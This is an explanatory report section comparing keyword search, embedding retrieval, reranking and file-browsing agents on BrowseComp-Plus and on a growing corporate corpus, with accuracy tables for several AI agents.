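An agent that searches repeatedly can rephrase a failed query, so a strong agent might not need a good retriever. BrowseComp-Plus can test this because its corpus stays fixed at about 100,000 documents while the agent or the retriever changes. Each search returns the first 512 tokens of each of five documents. The table compares keyword search with an 8B Qwen3 embedding model.

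| Agent | No search | Keyword search | Embeddings | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 → 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

For these 2025 agents, the better retriever raised the retrieval gain by about half for GPT-5 and more than doubled it for Opus 4. It also made most agents search less, so GPT-5 cost about 10% less over the whole benchmark. Chen and colleagues suspect that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on the questions, which would explain their high scores without search. This would make comparisons between agents less reliable, but would matter less for comparing two retrievers with the same agent.

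Repeated searching makes up for part of a retriever's weakness. With each full question submitted as a single query, the top five results from keyword search included 1.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 14.5% for the embedding model. By writing its own queries, GPT-5 found 61.7% of the supporting documents with keyword search and 79.0% with embeddings. But this takes many searches. GPT-OSS-120B scored 24.9% with embeddings at its low reasoning setting, using about two searches per question, and 23.7% with keyword search at its medium setting, using almost ten.

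Reranking also helped more here than on MMLU. When an 8B language model reordered the top 20 results of each search, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 47.1%. The agent receives only five results from each search, and supporting documents are rare, so moving a supporting document into the top five can determine whether the agent finds the answer. In a separate test, letting GPT-4.1 open full documents raised its accuracy to 43.6%.

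The corpus favours retrieval because it contains documents that support every answer. The researchers also used o3 to propose those documents, which may have biased the corpus towards pages that OpenAI's models find easily. GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it searched with Google instead of using this corpus.

### Keyword search in a growing corpus

Coding agents often work without a retriever, instead listing folders, searching for exact strings and opening files. Wang and colleagues compared this approach with keyword search and embeddings on the records of a fictional company, including emails, chats, tickets and meeting transcripts. They asked the same 500 questions at each of several corpus sizes. The smallest corpus held every relevant document and a fixed set of misleading ones, so enlarging it only added background material.

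The agent could call the language model up to 80 times per question, while the other two methods each gave the same model five chunks of text. The score is the share of required facts in an answer, counted only if the answer is correct.

| Documents | Tokens | Keyword search | File-browsing agent | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7% | 77.4% | 58.1% |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1% | 69.9% | 51.0% |
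| 42,587 | 50 million | 61.2% | 58.9% | 40.7% |
| 131,876 | 155 million | 55.2% | 50.9% | 36.0% |
| 511,959 | 601 million | 50.5% | 30.7% | 29.9% |

Keyword search overtook the agent at around 10 million tokens, although the two stayed fairly close until the corpus was much larger. All three methods got worse as the corpus grew, with keyword search losing 24 points. Growth often improved answers in the corpora discussed earlier because it added useful text, but the text added here contained nothing useful.

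The agent had trouble finding documents because its string search returned at most 30 matching files, unranked, and a common word matches far more than that in a large corpus. With the full corpus, it found at least one relevant document for 39% of a sample of 150 questions, compared with 72% for keyword search. When the agent did find one, it scored 85.9%, while keyword search scored 73.8% on the questions where that method found one. These two groups of questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

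Wang and colleagues then replaced the agent's file tools with a keyword search tool. On the same 150 questions with the full corpus, the agent's score rose from 36.9% to 69.4%, compared with 54.8% for keyword search alone. It used about a ninth as many tokens as it had with the file tools, but still 17 times as many as a single keyword search. Ranking the whole corpus and searching in several steps therefore work well together.

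Methods that build a graph of the people, things and relations in a corpus did not solve the scaling problem. The best of them, HippoRAG 2, scored 41.0% on the corpus of 155 million tokens, 14 points below keyword search. Building its graph required a language model to process 724 million tokens.

How far keyword search leads embeddings depends on the questions. Questions about a company often include exact names and terms, and many of the misleading documents were close in meaning to the right ones but gave the wrong version, date or decision. When the researchers reworded the questions, keyword search fell from above 80% to 63.9% on the smallest corpus, still ahead of embeddings (51.8%) but behind the agent (73.3%). The crossover might therefore come at a larger corpus size for users who don't know the exact terms. The embedding model was also small, with 0.6 billion parameters.

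On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions avoid obvious search terms, embeddings did better than keyword search, but a larger corpus favoured keyword search there too. When Chen and colleagues made the corpus nearly 100 times larger by adding almost 10 million educational web pages, Qwen3 32B's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the 8B embedding model. Keyword search gives more weight to rare words, and the researchers think the additional pages improved its estimate of which words are rare.
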